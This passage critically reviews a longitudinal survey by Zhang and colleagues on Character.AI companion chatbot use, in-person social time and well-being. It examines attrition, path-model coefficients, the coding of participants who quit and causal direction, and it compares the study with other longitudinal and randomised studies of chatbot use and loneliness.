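Most of the 1,182 had probably taken part in the first survey too. Both studies had the same entry rules, pay and questionnaire length, and Zhang and colleagues were still collecting answers for the first survey when the follow-up's baseline began. The samples are also very similar. In the first survey, 40.3% of participants were single and 49.9% had used the platform for over a year, compared with 40.6% and 49.5% in the follow-up's baseline. Average pride in using chatbots was 4.10 in one and 4.03 in the other. The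 researchers don't mention an overlap, but the original 1,131 people plus some 50 later recruits would produce about these figures. If the samples do overlap this much, the follow-up isn't an independent check on the first survey.

Only 37% of the baseline participants returned, mainly because almost 60% were no longer active on Prolific and the researchers could not contact them. About 92% of the rest took part. Those who returned had lower interaction intensity and lower well-being at baseline than those who didn't, and they were more often single. The average well-being score was about 4.8 among the 1,182 people at baseline and 4.4 among the 439 at follow-up. These averages don't show whether users became unhappier, because the people who returned already had lower well-being at baseline and none of the paper's tables gives their baseline average.

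### Who stayed, and how their use changed

People who used chatbots more intensely at baseline were more likely to still be chatting a year later, with the odds nearly doubling for each standard deviation of intensity. People who mainly used chatbots for companionship at baseline were no more likely to stay than other users.

Among the 331 who stayed, the number who described their chatbot as some kind of companion rose from 173 to 217. Some of these people may have been describing role-play, because GPT-5-mini, the OpenAI model that classified the descriptions, was instructed to count "roleplay partner" as both companionship and entertainment.

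Zhang and colleagues argue that companionship can develop from repeated use, even among people who did not come for it. Baseline intensity predicted later companionship use, with a coefficient of 0.32 when users rated their own companionship use and 0.20 when GPT-5-mini classified their descriptions. But they counted people who quit as having no companionship use, and less intense users were more likely to quit, which accounts for part of the association. Among those who stayed, the coefficient for descriptions falls to 0.10 and its interval includes zero.

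The coefficient for self-rated use is more robust (0.28), but the question changed between surveys. At follow-up, participants rated each use separately instead of choosing one, so someone who had always used chatbots partly for companionship could look like a new companionship user.

### Two path models

Zhang and colleagues fitted path models to connect use with well-being. A path model chains regressions so that the outcome of one becomes a predictor in the next. All the coefficients below are in standard deviations.

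The engagement model asks whether people who start out as intense users remain so, and whether continued intensity goes with lower well-being. One regression predicts follow-up intensity from baseline intensity. Another predicts follow-up well-being from follow-up intensity, baseline intensity and baseline well-being. Both adjust for age, gender, relationship status and length of use. Multiplying the two links gives the indirect association:

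0.42 × −0.08 = −0.03

A user who starts one standard deviation above average in intensity is likely to be 0.42 standard deviations above average a year later. Each additional standard deviation of intensity at follow-up is associated with a well-being score 0.08 standard deviations lower than the person's baseline answers would predict. Multiplying the two figures gives a tiny difference in well-being of −0.03 standard deviations, or roughly 0.05 points on the seven-point scale.

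The researchers ran the same model for companionship use and self-disclosure.

| Measure of use | Baseline use to follow-up use | Follow-up use to follow-up well-being | Indirect association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction intensity | 0.42 | −0.08 (p = .025) | −0.03 (p = .025) |
| Companionship, self-rated | 0.23 | −0.06 (p = .101) | −0.01 (p = .103) |
| Companionship, in description | 0.28 | −0.06 (p = .040) | −0.02 (p = .037) |
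| Self-disclosure | 0.29 | −0.07 (p = .056) | −0.02 (p = .048) |

The abstract describes the association with lower well-being as consistent. All the coefficients are in the same direction, but three of the indirect associations only just pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the one for self-rated companionship does not.

Baseline use had no clear direct association with later well-being on any of the four measures. For intensity, the direct coefficient was −0.03, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.06, so a small effect in either direction remains possible.

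The displacement model adds the time participants spent with other people in person, including colleagues and classmates. Each standard deviation of follow-up intensity went with 0.17 standard deviations less in-person time, and each standard deviation of in-person time went with well-being 0.14 higher:

−0.17 × 0.14 = −0.02

This fits the social displacement hypothesis. The abstract also contains a stronger claim, that the links with well-being were "mainly explained by lower in-person social interaction". But in the model, in-person time accounts for only about 30% of the association (−0.02, with −0.06 remaining). The claim seems to be based on the remaining −0.06 no longer being statistically significant (p = .074). Among the 331 people who stayed, the part explained by in-person time is still −0.02, but the remainder is −0.11 and clearly significant.

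### What a year between surveys does not settle

Follow-up intensity, in-person time and well-being all come from the same questionnaire, so the last step in each model cannot establish which changed first. Someone who loses a job nine months after the first survey may feel worse, see fewer people and chat more, all because of the job loss. Adjusting for baseline well-being does not remove this effect, because the job loss came later.

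The baseline survey did not ask about in-person time, so the models can't show whether heavy users began to see less of other people or had always seen little of them. The regression that predicts in-person time also leaves out baseline well-being. People who were unhappy a year earlier may both chat more and go out less, which would produce some of the −0.17.

Zhang and colleagues also didn't test whether low well-being leads to heavier use. They could have made a first attempt with the data they had by adding baseline well-being to the regression that predicts follow-up intensity.

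The researchers did check whether their results depend on when they measured chatbot use. They simulated use at moments between the two surveys by taking weighted averages of each person's baseline and follow-up answers, sometimes adding random noise. The association with follow-up well-being stayed negative throughout, but an average of two answers contains no new information about the months in between. The association was also weakest when the baseline answers had the most weight, and those are the only answers that clearly came before the outcome.

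### Quitters and missing participants

Zhang and colleagues coded the 108 quitters' follow-up intensity, companionship use and self-disclosure as zero. They standardised the intensity items before averaging them, so zero on the finished intensity scale is the score of an average user. If they entered the quitters' zeros on that scale, quitters would count as more intense users than people who still chatted occasionally. If they entered the zeros before standardising, quitters would correctly score below almost everyone.

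The paper doesn't specify which, but the results suggest that quitters got low scores. Among people who stayed, men had lower intensity than women (−0.22). With quitters included, the difference disappears (0.02). Men were somewhat more likely to stay, so low scores for quitters would pull the women's average down more than the men's. If quitters had received average scores, the gap should have shrunk only a little.

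The main finding holds without the 108 people who quit. Among the 331 who stayed, the link between follow-up intensity and well-being is −0.12, stronger than the −0.08 in the full group. If the quitters did get low intensity scores, this difference also suggests that their well-being was lower than the trend among other users would predict. None of the tables compares the well-being of people who quit and people who stayed. It is also unclear what quitting means, because the paper describes the 108 people in one place as having stopped using Character.AI and in another as no longer using chatbots. Someone who had moved to a different companion app would fit only the first description.

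The selection correction relies on the number of approved Prolific tasks, which strongly predicted who came back. The correction made little difference to the well-being equation.

### Why intensity changed sign

In the first survey, more intense users had higher well-being (+0.27 points per standard deviation). In the follow-up, they had lower well-being than their earlier answers predicted. Nobody has tested why, so the explanations here are conjecture.

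The two analyses measure different things, and both results could be true of the same people. For example, a proud, heavy user's well-being score might fall from 5.5 to 5.3 over a year while a light user's stays at 4.5. The first survey would show the heavy user's higher score, and the follow-up would show the decline, even though the heavy user still scores higher than the light user.

The people who returned may also differ from those who didn't. The chat-log donors in the first survey, who also had lower intensity and well-being than other participants, showed no positive association either. Perhaps the full sample included people who agreed with almost every statement, out of enthusiasm or to finish quickly. They would score high on both intensity and well-being, which would create a positive association, and the careless ones would be less likely to last on Prolific. Average pride in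 using chatbots was 4.03 at baseline but only 2.84 at follow-up, the largest difference on any intensity item. But if people who agree with everything had dropped out, returners should have scored lower on self-disclosure, and they did not.

Zhang and colleagues could distinguish these explanations by repeating the first survey's regression on the 439 returners' baseline answers. If the coefficient for intensity is still clearly positive, the sign changed because of the adjustment for earlier well-being. If not, it changed at least partly because of who returned.

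### Better tests of direction, on other products

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) tested whether using chatbots socially predicts later loneliness and whether loneliness predicts later use. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times, four months apart. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys, PsyPost reported. Between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially at any one time.

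Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. But they measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still went on to use chatbots more, but heavier use did not predict a loss of connection. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore stronger than the evidence for the reverse. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether loneliness leads to chatbot use.

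These results may not carry over to Character.AI. Folk and Dunn counted asking any chatbot for advice on life decisions as social use, which is very different from romantic roleplay with a fictional character. Their participants were also older, with an average age of 40, compared with 30 in the Character.AI baseline. Folk and Dunn surveyed people four times and asked about major events such as breakups and moves, but they still urge caution, since an unrecorded change in someone's life could affect both loneliness and chatbot use.

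An experiment deals with this problem by assigning people to groups at random. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, did this with 183 people, using a companion chatbot group and a control group. Over 21 days, using the chatbot had no significant effect on participants' social health or relationships. With so few people, though, the study could easily have missed a small effect, and using an assigned chatbot for three weeks is different from what users do when they talk for years with characters they chose.

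Zhao and colleagues instead randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, using a browser extension that blocked 36 AI sites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the experiment. The 14-day group also reported more in-person interactions (0.18) and more social support (0.10), but the researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being.

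This is the best evidence of the three that AI use can affect loneliness, but it has some weak points. In the 14-day group, 85.9% finished the final survey, compared with 74.3% in the one-day group, probably because the bonus for complying was $80 for two weeks and $5.71 for one day. The researchers also analyzed all the survey waves, although the plan they had preregistered (published in advance) used only the first and last. An analysis closer to the plan, with an adjustment for dropouts, gave similar estimates. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced how they described their social lives. People who normally spent more time per day with AI did not benefit more from giving it up, although they should have under a simple displacement account.

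The experiment can't show what would happen if Character.AI users gave up their characters. Of the participants, 84.4% used AI most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without AI they had asked family, friends or colleagues for help instead. Someone who gives up a character they regard as a friend or lover might also turn to other people, or might lose a source of comfort. Zhao and colleagues also admitted only people who were willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, so a similar experiment on Character.AI would probably miss the most attached users, whom people worry about most.
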